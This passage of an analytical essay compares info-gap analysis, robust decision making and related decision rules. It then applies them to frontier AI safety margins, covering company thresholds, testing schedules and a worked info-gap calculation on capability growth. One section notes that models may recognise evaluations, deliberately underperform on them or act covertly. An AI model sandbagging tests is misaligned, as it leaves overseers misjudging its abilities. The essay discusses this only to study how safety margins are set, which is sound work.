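
If she is willing to assign a probability P to the plant being present, the search with the lowest expected cost lasts ½ ln(14P) hours. For P = 0.4, this is 0.86 hours. If P is below about 7%, she should not search.

| Rule | Search time (hours) | Total if absent | Expected total if present | Expected total if P = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1.32 | 1.32 | 2.82 | 1.92 |
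| Minimax regret | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3.49 | 1.80 |
| Least expected cost for P = 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 3.11 | 1.76 |

If P is 0.4, the choice of rule hardly matters, because even maximin's expected total is only about 10 minutes more than that of the best search. The choice matters more if the plant is rare. At P = 0.05, the expected total is 1.39 hours for the maximin search and 0.81 for the minimax regret search, but only 0.40 for not searching. A manager who followed maximin at hundreds of such sites would waste about an hour per site on average.

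With a limit of 5 hours, the info-gap search was much longer, at 2.9 hours, because it also guarded against errors in the detection rate and the extra cost. If the manager tightens the limit to 2.82 hours, the info-gap search time is also 1.32 hours, with no robustness.

She could also apply info-gap analysis to the probability of presence, starting from an estimate of 0.4. If she limits the expected total to 2 hours, the most robust search lasts 0.99 hours and stays within the limit for any probability up to 0.51. With a limit of 2.5 hours, it lasts 1.20 hours and stays within the limit for probabilities up to about 0.80. As she relaxes the limit from 1.76 to 2.82 hours, the most robust search changes from the one with the lowest expected total to the maximin search. It is never as short as the 0.67-hour minimax-regret search, because only a higher probability than she estimated can push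 the expected total over the limit, whereas minimax regret also counts the time wasted if the plant is absent.

McCarthy also gives a solution for a manager who wants the best chance of keeping the actual total, not the expected total, within a limit T. If T is between 1 and 8 hours, she should search for T − 1 hours, which leaves just enough time to control the plant if she finds it. With a limit of 5 hours, she would search for 4. At P = 0.4, the 4-hour search has about a 0.013% chance of exceeding the limit, compared with 7% for the 0.86-hour search.

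This answer does not use the probability of presence or the detection rate, so errors in them cannot change it. But it means spending 4 hours at every site, even one that is almost certainly clear. The rule also assumes that managers are indifferent to costs on either side of a threshold, and McCarthy doubts that many are.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed robust decision making (RDM) around 2000. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts run a computer model of each strategy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for strategies that do reasonably well in most of them. They also identify the conditions under which each strategy fails, so that people can improve it and test it again.

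*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the method with a climate policy study by Robalino and Lempert (2000), which compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. The study's model simulated many different energy users whose decisions affected the economy and one another. Robalino and Lempert set a plausible range for each uncertain number and used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations of values. They then varied the five most important numbers, held the others at their averages, and measured each policy's regret.

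The combination could do better than a tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and either the technologies became more productive at larger scale or users learned about them by adopting them. Robalino and Lempert also worked out which probabilities would favour each policy. The combination was preferable if severe climate damage and departures from standard economic assumptions were both at least moderately probable. A policymaker could use this result without naming exact probabilities.

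RDM needs a model, a list of strategies, a plausible range for each unknown and a standard for acceptable performance. Because it does not need a nominal estimate, RDM avoids Sniedovich's main objection to info-gap analysis. An RDM analyst comparing designs A and B from the earlier example would test both at values from 0 to 100 and report that A fails above 20 and B fails below 5.

An RDM analyst still has to decide which futures are plausible, how many to draw from each part of the range, and how much regret is acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on acceptable regret in the RDM literature and assume that users set their own threshold.

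### Comparing info-gap analysis with RDM

In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues used both methods to choose a path for greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might change abruptly past some threshold. The methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. They differ in the order of the steps of the analysis, the treatment of gains and losses, and the handling of imprecise probabilities.

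The comparison is useful because the team included a developer of RDM and a researcher who had defended info-gap analysis. But agreement on one problem is weak evidence that the methods are interchangeable. For designs A and B, the methods would agree if the estimate were 30 and could disagree if it were 10. Such a study also can't show which method gives better decisions, because nobody yet knows how the emissions paths would turn out.

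The choice of RDM version can matter too. *On Considering Robustness in the Search Phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compares three versions that consider robustness at different stages. In the first, analysts find strategies that do well in a single reference scenario, then test them in others. The second uses several reference scenarios, and the third looks for robust strategies across many scenarios from the start.

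The first version partly brings back the problem of the starting estimate. If the reference scenario were a value of 2, for example, design B would fail the initial search and the analyst would never test it against the other values. RDM avoids relying on one estimate only if the analyst also avoids doing so when she lists the strategies.

### Sets of probabilities

Someone who cannot give one probability may still be able to give a range. The plant manager might think the chance of presence is between 0.2 and 0.6. She can then use a set of probabilities instead of choosing one.

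One rule for such sets, Γ-minimax, selects the option whose highest expected cost over the set is lowest. For the manager, this is the 1.06-hour search, which is best at P = 0.6. A more permissive rule, maximality, rejects an option only if some other option has a lower expected cost under every probability in the set. This leaves every search from 0.51 to 1.06 hours. If she knows nothing about P, maximality rules out only searches longer than 1.32 hours. Maximality reflects how little she knows, but she needs another reason to choose among the remaining options.

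Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, compared info-gap analysis with this approach and with a Bayesian one. In their example, a border inspector must decide how many animals to test in a herd of 250. Missing an infection costs 10 million units. If any animal tests positive, the whole herd is slaughtered, which costs 100,000 units. The tests are nearly perfect, but testing m animals costs 1,000(m − 1)² units, so large samples are expensive.

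The main unknown is the probability that any one animal is infected. In the info-gap model, this probability can be anywhere from zero to h, so the nominal estimate is that the herd is healthy. For each limit on the expected cost, Troffaes and Gosling found the number of tests that keeps the expected cost within the limit up to the highest infection probability. They then used that probability as the upper end of a range and found which numbers of tests were maximal.

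| Limit on expected cost (millions) | Most robust number of tests | Infection probability tolerated | Maximal numbers of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.021% | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.043% | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.091% | 1 to 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.148% | 1 to 10 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.216% | 1 to 13 |

The Bayesian analysis gave similar answers. With an average infection probability of 0.16%, 10 tests had the lowest expected cost, at 3.0 million.

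The cost formula makes one test free and charges 1,000 for doing none, which is why testing no animals never looks sensible in the table. If not testing cost nothing, it would be the cheapest choice for a healthy herd and would also be maximal.

In every row, the info-gap choice is one of the maximal options, and Troffaes and Gosling proved that this holds much more generally. Let L*(h) be the lowest expected cost that any option can guarantee at horizon h. If the requirement equals L*(h) and L* rises immediately beyond h, no option can meet the requirement at a larger horizon. The most robust options are therefore the ones that meet it at h, which are exactly the Γ-minimax options at h. Every Γ-minimax option is maximal, so the info-gap choice is maximal too.

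If L* keeps rising from zero to h, the info-gap choices for all the smaller horizons are also maximal at h. An analyst can therefore find some of the maximal options by varying the requirement. In the herd problem she finds all of them, because the estimated probability is zero and the true one can only be higher. When the estimate could be wrong in either direction, she may miss some. Suppose the plant manager starts from a probability of 0.4 and allows an error of 0.2 either way. Her info-gap choices run from 0.86 to 1.06 hours, but the maximal searches run from 0.51 to 1.06 hours. She misses the shorter searches, which are best if the plant is less likely to be present than she estimated.

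The conditions matter when costs jump. Suppose one option's worst-case cost is h up to a horizon of 1 and 3 + h beyond it, and another's is always 1 higher. With a limit of 3, both have a robustness of 1, so info-gap analysis ranks them equally, although the first always has the lower worst-case cost. In other cases, Γ-minimax produces the tie. If two options cost nothing up to a horizon of 1, and only one still costs nothing up to 2, Γ-minimax at a horizon of 1 ranks them equally, while info-gap analysis selects the better one.

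The theorem is a good answer to the claim that info-gap choices are irrational by the standards of probability theory. It does not answer the objection about the starting estimate, because its set of probabilities is built from the same estimate. If the truth lies outside that set, a maximal option can be a poor choice.

### Robust satisficing in operations research

In operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, "robust satisficing" also refers to a different calculation, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced in *Robust Satisficing* (2023). That paper cites Ben-Haim's work. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* applies the idea to decisions based on uncertain predictions.

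The decision-maker sets a target cost f₀ that she would like to meet if her prediction p̃ is right. She then chooses the option whose cost can exceed the target by the least in proportion to the error:

$$\min_{x,\ \alpha\ge 0}\ \alpha\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x,p)\le f_0+\alpha\,d(\tilde p,p)\ \text{ for every possible } p$$

Here f(x, p) is the cost of option x if the true value is p, and d measures how far p is from the prediction. A small α means the cost rises above the target only slowly as the error grows.

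Unlike info-gap robustness, this method accounts for how far an option falls short of the target, so the two can favor different options. In the clinic's case, where battery A lasts at least 8 − h hours and battery B at least 10 − 2h, info-gap analysis selected B for a target of 7 hours. But at the largest possible error, h = 3, A falls 2 hours short, or 0.67 hours per unit of error, and B falls 3 hours short, or 1 hour per unit. The newer method therefore selects A, as maximin did. A is the better choice if each additional hour lost adds to the harm.

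Kurtz and van Parys studied how this newer form of robust satisficing relates to robust optimization. If the problem is convex, which roughly means that the decision-maker can blend options and that the costs are well behaved, at least one satisficing solution is also the robust optimum for some size of error. The decision-maker could therefore have found that solution through robust optimization, by fixing the size of the uncertainty set.

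They also give an example with three separate options in which this fails. At an error of size γ, the worst-case costs are:

- 2γ for the first option
- 1 + γ for the second
- about 0.5 + 1.77γ for the third

The first option has the lowest worst-case cost for errors up to 1, the second has the lowest for larger errors, and the third never has the lowest. If the target is 0.5, robust satisficing still selects the third, because the second misses the target even when the prediction is right, and the first's worst-case cost rises faster with error than the third's, at a rate of 2 instead of 1.77. A satisficing solution therefore may not be robustly optimal at any level of uncertainty.

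This result does not apply to info-gap analysis. With a requirement of 0.5, the first option tolerates an error of 0.25, the third meets the requirement only if there is no error, and the second fails even then. Info-gap analysis therefore selects the first option, which is the robust optimum at an error of 0.25, as Troffaes and Gosling's theorem implies.

Kurtz and van Parys propose another method, which requires neither a target nor a single size of error. At each size of error, they measure the gap between an option's guaranteed result and the best guarantee any option could give. In the simplest version, they choose the option whose largest gap is smallest. Battery A's largest gap is 2 hours, at h = 0, and battery B's is 1 hour, at h = 3, so the clinic should buy B. The choice still depends on the range of possible errors. If errors up to 5 were possible, B's largest gap would be 3 hours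 and the clinic should buy A.

They tested this method on problems of choosing the cheapest adequate set from 50 items with uncertain costs. It generally gave a better balance between average and worst costs than robust optimization, minimax regret or robust satisficing. When the data contained a few extreme costs, however, some versions of the method had higher worst-case costs than most of the other methods. The results of robust satisficing depended heavily on the target.

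### Whether robust satisficing is a good general rule

Simon recommended satisficing partly because people have limited time and ability to calculate. In *What Makes a Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue that when no meaningful probabilities are available, robust satisficing is the right standard even for someone with unlimited ability to calculate.

Schwartz and colleagues' main example is a student choosing a college. They suggest that she look for one that would still be satisfactory if many of her guesses about it were wrong. She could instead score each college on everything that matters to her, weight the scores and pick the highest total, but the scores are guesses, her interests may change, and she cannot foresee whether she will like her roommate.

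They deny that this implicitly introduces probabilities. Suppose the student wants to study field biology, and one college has three suitable professors while another has only one. The first college can lose two of them and still suit her, and she can see this without knowing how likely anyone is to leave. The count uses no probabilities, but it treats every departure as an equally large error. If the three professors are all about to retire and the other college's professor has just arrived, the count is a poor guide. She needs to judge how easily each loss could happen, which is the same difficulty as choosing an error scale.

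The case for choosing the most robust option is more convincing when several options look about equally good. The differences in quality among excellent colleges may be smaller than a student's uncertainty about any one of them, in which case comparing their expected values more finely is pointless. The colleges could still differ greatly in how well they would suit her if something went wrong. She then gives up little by choosing the most robust one, even if she doubts that this is the right rule in general.

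Sniedovich objects that Schwartz and colleagues describe robust satisficing as finding the option that is good enough under the widest range of conditions, but use info-gap analysis, which covers only conditions around one estimate. He is right about this, as designs A and B showed. He adds that researchers had proposed choosing by the widest range as early as 1972. He also complains that the article does not explain how to decide what is good enough, though a robustness curve partly helps with that.

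Mogensen and Thorstad examine the version of the rule that RDM researchers recommend, which does concern the range of conditions. They find it intuitively appealing because many other rules base the decision on only one or two extreme views. Under Γ-minimax, for example, each option is evaluated using only the probabilities that are worst for it. A slight disadvantage under extreme assumptions can therefore rule out a policy that does much better under moderate ones.

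But comparing ranges requires a way to measure them. If one policy is satisfactory in 80 of 100 scenarios and another in 60, preferring the first for that reason amounts to giving each scenario a probability of 1%. This is a serious problem for people who turned to the rule because they had no probabilities. Using a set of probability distributions instead does not obviously help. If someone gives equal weight to a 20% and a 60% chance of disaster, she is back to a single probability of 40%.

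Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that perhaps no distribution in the set is correct, and the whole set represents an imprecise opinion. The share of the set that favours a policy would then not be a probability. They are unsure whether this reply will persuade people, and they acknowledge that it does not work for scenarios, since exactly one scenario will come true. Info-gap analysis avoids the objection because it measures distance from an estimate instead of counting scenarios.

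They also argue that a robust option should be satisfactory in many cases instead of the best in many cases, using an analogy in which each probability distribution is a voter. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone. If the combined policy comes in two versions and its supporters split evenly, each version gets 30% of first choices and the tax wins with 40%. If voters can instead approve every policy they find satisfactory, both combined versions can get 60% and the tax loses.

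This is a good argument against counting only first choices, but the result now depends on what each voter finds satisfactory. If the standard is so low that every voter approves all three policies, they tie. If it is so high that voters approve only their favourites, the tax wins again.

Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that experience can settle whether the rule is good for long-term policy, because the methods are recent and the results of such policies take decades to appear. They conclude that the case for the rule must rest mainly on whether its principles seem reasonable.

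## How safety margins for frontier AI are set now

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have to judge how close each new model is to being dangerous. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic tests its models, compares the results with the threshold and decides whether its safeguards are adequate.

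The safety margin is the room between the ability that testers measure and the threshold. It has to cover weak testing, because the testers may not have seen the model's best performance. It also has to cover progress before the next test, and the possibility that the threshold is too high. If a is the measured ability and T the threshold, the model stays below the level at which serious harm becomes possible only if

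$$a+e+g\le T-t$$

where e is the ability that the tests missed, g is the growth in ability before the next test, and t is how far the threshold is above the true danger level.

For example, suppose a company sets its threshold at 50% success on a set of dangerous tasks, and a model scores 30%, which leaves a margin of 20 points. Suppose also that better prompting would have added 10 points, that improvements before the next test will add another 8, and that the danger actually begins at 45%. The margin would cover any one of these errors but not all three, because the model would reach 48%, above the true danger level.

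### Why there is no validated capability model

An engineer can calculate how far a load will bend a beam using a formula that others have tested on real beams. The equivalent for AI would be a validated capability model, which would predict what a determined user could get an AI system to do, given the system's training and the user's tools. Researchers would have checked its predictions against new systems and would know how far off they tend to be. The model would also have to connect test scores with harm, for instance by estimating how much an AI system with a given biology score raises someone's chance of making a weapon.

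Nobody has such a model, and Anthropic's early attempt at a numerical margin shows the difficulty. Its first policy, in 2023, set the margin in effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Using three times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient counts as nine times the effective compute. Anthropic wanted a sixfold buffer below each threshold and planned to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. That growth would have left a factor of 6/4 = 1.5, the same as the safety factor of the 4-metre beam.

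Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It had relied instead on observation and rough forecasts. The company thought this posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later.

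Dropping a number that nobody could justify was reasonable, but it also removed a rule that outsiders could check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025 allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which left the required distance to judgement. By February 2026, Anthropic found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached one of the thresholds for automating AI research. It said that ruling this out required assessments more subjective than it would like.

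### Anthropic's current policy

The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 has no numerical buffer. Instead, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months assessing the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public.

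Whether those intervals are short enough depends on the rate of progress. Anthropic illustrates a doubling of that rate with an example in which effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of the normal ninefold. The old sixfold buffer would then last about five months instead of ten, so a model could use up the whole buffer between two reports six months apart. The separate analyses reduce this danger, but the company is required to produce one only after it notices that a model is significantly more capable.

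The thresholds are uncertain too. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, when it said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold is met, for example, if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. To judge this, the company has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can measure directly.

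Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met in a securities filing of 10 November 2026, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Acting on expected progress gives a company a margin of time to prepare before a model arrives. But the length of that margin depends on a forecast, which outsiders have little basis for checking without a validated capability model.

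A margin is also useful only if the company acts when the margin runs out. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

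### OpenAI and the Astra case

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says that the company includes "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but it does not say how large they should be. It also says that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This puts the burden of proof on anyone claiming that a model is safe. How cautious the rule is depends on how much evidence OpenAI needs to rule out a crossing.

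OpenAI applied similar reasoning to its model Astra in August 2026. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches a Critical threshold also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

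On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by extending its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The slowdown was a response to a recent security incident involving Hugging Face as well as to the threshold.

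On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold. Because OpenAI had treated a possible crossing as a real one, it had brought in the extra monitoring 25 days before it was sure the monitoring was needed. This is good evidence that the rule can be useful, although a single case cannot show how often it would seriously delay a model that turned out to be harmless.

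The case also suggests that the margin was thin, because the warning came when Astra might already have been at the threshold. OpenAI had started earlier with biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it set out steps to strengthen safeguards and expand testing.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Of the three companies, Google DeepMind has the rule closest to an engineer's safety margin. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. For each level it also sets an alert threshold, meant to give warning if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, already included plans for early warning tests that would leave "an adequate safety buffer" between rounds of testing.

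Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert thresholds if faster progress makes the buffer too small. This is sensible, but the framework's description of the process gives neither the buffer's size nor a formula for it. The framework states that assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

The company may also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sometimes right, because a test can turn out to be easier than its designers intended. But if the company raises the alert threshold each time a model reaches it, the buffer shrinks. To guard against this, the company could publish the old and new thresholds with the evidence for the change.

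The April 2026 version also added tracked capability levels, which are lower and cover significant rather than severe risks. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described these as an improvement but criticized the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

### The European Code of Practice

European rules also refer to safety margins. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for providers of the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary and offers companies one way to comply with their obligations under the EU's AI Act, according to a statement in *AI Act Documents* by the chairs who led the drafting.

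According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the chapter requires a full risk assessment just before release, in which developers must compare each risk with tiers set in advance, allow for the effect of their safeguards, and "quantify the safety margin". In doing so, they must consider earlier gaps or limitations in their tests and the possibility that the safeguards fail.

American weapons laboratories do something similar for warheads they cannot test, dividing each margin by an estimate of the error. A developer could do the same if it had recorded how far its earlier tests understated what models later proved able to do. If past results had been up to 15 points too low, a margin of 20 points would give a ratio of about 1.3. OpenAI's framework, which serves as its public summary under the Code, gives no such figure, though the company may have one in unpublished documents.

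### How far tests understate ability

Testers can easily underestimate a model by giving it too few attempts. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a test that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. A user who can make 20 independent attempts, and can recognize a success, has a 64% chance of getting at least one. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason step by step, but it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

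Statistics can deal with part of this error. If a model fails all of 30 independent attempts, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%, and more attempts would narrow the range. But more attempts can't show what the model could do with a technique or tool invented after the test. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities. This is sound, but to show that a model is below a threshold, the company must also judge how much higher its true ability could be.

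A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. In the worst case, it underperforms on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that models may be better at acting covertly. It adds that relevant abilities could change suddenly with scale.

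These limitations do not show how many points an analyst should add to a test score. They also cast doubt on using past errors as a guide. If more capable models are better at recognizing tests, the tests may understate their abilities by more, and a margin based on older models would be too small for the models where it matters most. A developer can look for evidence of this by comparing test results with what people later get the same model to do, but such comparisons will miss any ability that is still hidden.

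### Criticism of the companies' confidence

In 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' safety policies in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They objected that several policies treated a model's measured ability as its actual ability, and that all made too little allowance for tests that wrongly clear a model. They also thought the companies should have estimated the total risk, including risks nobody had thought of, instead of concentrating on listing particular dangers.

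The companies have since replaced the versions the essay reviewed, so some of its criticism is out of date. OpenAI now treats a single round of testing as a lower bound and says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of its four risk categories. Anthropic now assesses its overall level of risk and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. But its August report states its main conclusions in phrases such as "very unlikely", which different readers may interpret quite differently. The criticism that companies do not say how much risk they would accept still matters, because without such a limit it is hard to judge whether a margin is large enough.

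Collman and colleagues want companies to put a number on their uncertainty, even if the number is a guess, and to update it as they learn more. A guess that others can see and criticize is better than a hidden one. However, someone who follows Ben-Haim would doubt that a guessed probability should decide whether a company releases a model. The two positions are compatible if the company publishes its guess and checks how wrong the guess could be before the decision would change.

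*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) examines why ordinary risk management is difficult to apply to frontier AI. Most existing AI standards were written for systems with narrow uses. Safety standards usually start from a product's intended use and operating conditions, but people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. The paper distinguishes between problems on which scientists disagree, problems where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and problems where people know what to do but have not done it.

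That distinction is useful for AI margins. Scientists do not yet know how to predict a new model's abilities, so ordering a company to do it would not work. But a company could already record its past testing errors and explain each change to an alert threshold, and the lack of a validated predictive model is not a good reason to omit either.

### Harms that nobody has imagined

A margin below a threshold protects only against the harms the threshold represents. Google DeepMind, for example, derives its critical levels from the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. A model could be far below every level and still be dangerous in a way no one foresaw.

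Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that this is the central difficulty in estimating catastrophic risk from AI. They say that Knight's uncertainty at least concerned events people could list, but that nobody can list all the events possible with frontier AI. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet.

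They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. The groups should work independently and repeat the process regularly. They base this on an exercise in which the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

Imagining possible catastrophes lets underwriters include events that are missing from past records. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year and a cost of $100 billion adds $1 billion a year to expected losses. Yet there is a 90% chance that it will not happen in any given decade, and an estimate based only on that decade's records would then leave it out. However, the underwriters have no past cases from which to estimate the event's probability, so their figures could still be badly wrong.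 Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the process cannot remove the deeper uncertainty.

Their argument also applies to info-gap analysis, because no horizon of uncertainty, however large, covers a harm that the analyst left out.

### Proposals to use robust methods

Mengesha (2026) recommends RAND's robust decision making for frontier AI policy in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Mengesha argues that company policies can control whether a particular model is released, but prepare society poorly for what happens if prevention fails. The paper proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in specified emergencies.

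Mengesha also argues that uncertain thresholds cause problems beyond the company that sets them. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, groups cooperated to avoid a disaster when they knew where the danger began, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold's location or consequences were uncertain. AI companies may likewise be less willing to accept a costly delay if they disagree about where the danger begins. The comparison is plausible, although a few competing companies, advised by lawyers and overseen by regulators, may not behave like participants in an experiment.

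The proposal is about coordination and does not calculate how large a margin any model needs. There appears to be no published info-gap analysis of a safety margin for an AI model, and none of the three companies describes its buffer in info-gap terms. OpenAI does something related when it accepts a risk. It records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold, but not how far a test result would have to be wrong for the justification to fail.

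## An info-gap analysis of an AI safety margin, worked through

An info-gap analysis of an AI safety margin needs a measure of a model's ability, a growth rate, a threshold and a testing schedule. The first two can come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

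The other two inputs are assumptions. Suppose a model becomes dangerous without stronger safeguards when its horizon reaches 100 hours, and its developer tests it every three months. The 100-hour threshold is made up, and no evidence connects it to any particular harm.

### The calculation

If the estimates are right, the horizon will grow to 27 × 2^(3/3.6), or about 48 hours, by the next test. That is less than half the threshold, which gives a safety factor of 2.08.

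The estimates of ability, growth and the threshold can all be wrong. Horizons grow by doubling, so it is natural to measure all three errors as factors. At a horizon of uncertainty h, the model's true ability can be up to 1 + h times the measured ability, growth can be up to 1 + h times as fast, and the true threshold can be lower by up to the same factor. Each error can only make things worse, so the worst case has all three at their limits. With measured ability a, doubling time D, test interval τ and threshold T, the model stays within the true threshold if

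$$a(1+h)\cdot 2^{(\tau/D)(1+h)}\le \frac{T}{1+h}$$

For the numbers above, this becomes

$$(1+h)^2\cdot 2^{0.833(1+h)}\le 3.70$$

The largest h that satisfies the condition is about 0.32. At that value, the model's true horizon is 35.5 hours today and doubles every 2.7 months, so it reaches the true threshold of 76 hours by the next test.

The plan can tolerate a much larger error in any one estimate if the other two are exact:

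| Error | Tests every 3 months | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ability higher than measured | Factor of 2.08 | Factor of 3.06 |
| Growth faster than estimated | Factor of 2.27 | Factor of 6.80 |
| True threshold lower than assumed | Factor of 2.08 | Factor of 3.06 |
| All three at once | Factor of 1.32 | Factor of 1.64 |

The plan fails if all three estimates are wrong by a third, although a developer who checked them one at a time might conclude that it could withstand errors of a factor of 2.

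### Whether a robustness of 0.32 is enough

Known errors in time horizons are larger than that. In a March review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says the confidence intervals often extend by a factor of 2 in both directions, mainly because it had only about 230 tasks and the result depends heavily on which ones it happened to include. If the true horizon today is 54 hours instead of 27, the model reaches 96 hours by the next test. Growth only 10% faster than estimated would then take it past 100 hours, even if the threshold is exactly right.

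Growth rates also change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated AI capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). The 3.6-month doubling time may already include much of that acceleration, so adding all of it again would be wrong. But another change of the same size is conceivable. If the growth rate doubled again, the model would reach 86 hours in three months, and if it tripled, 153 hours.

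A robustness of 0.32 is therefore too low to be reassuring, even if the 100-hour threshold were real.

### More frequent tests or stronger safeguards

With monthly tests, robustness doubles to about 0.64, because the model has less time to improve before the developer tests it again. More frequent testing helps most with errors in the growth rate but doesn't protect against errors in the threshold or in the test itself, so even continuous testing would raise robustness only to 0.92.

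Each evaluation also takes METR at least one to two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If the developer cannot act until two weeks after a test begins, the model has an extra half-month to improve. Robustness then falls to 0.26 with tests every three months and to 0.54 with monthly tests.

The developer could instead strengthen its safeguards, so that the model becomes dangerous only at a higher level of ability. With tests every three months, safeguards that raised the threshold from 100 to 188 hours would give a robustness of 0.64, the same as monthly tests.

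Comparing safety factors would not have shown this. Safeguards that raise the threshold to 150 hours give a safety factor of 150/48, or 3.12, while monthly tests with the original threshold give 100/33, or 3.06. The safeguards have a slightly higher safety factor, but their robustness is only 0.52 because an error in the growth rate accumulates for three months instead of one.

Costs aside, monthly tests are better than three-monthly tests whatever the estimates are, because a plan that keeps the model below the threshold for three months also does so for one. Monthly tests leave more room than the 188-hour safeguards if ability doubles faster than about every 2.2 months, and less if it doubles more slowly. This comparison doesn't depend on the measured horizon or the original threshold, provided the safeguards raise the threshold by the same factor. The developer therefore needs to judge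 whether a doubling time below 2.2 months is realistic, which is much easier than interpreting a robustness of 0.64.

Testing alone does not stop the margin from shrinking. If the model improves as expected, the robustness with monthly tests falls from 0.64 now to 0.51, 0.39 and 0.28 over the next three months. The developer needs a rule for when to act. It can choose a minimum robustness and solve the condition for the highest measured horizon at which it can still wait for the next test:

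| Required robustness | Tests every 3 months | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 hours | 82 hours |
| 0.5 | 19 hours | 33 hours |
| 1 | 8 hours | 17 hours |

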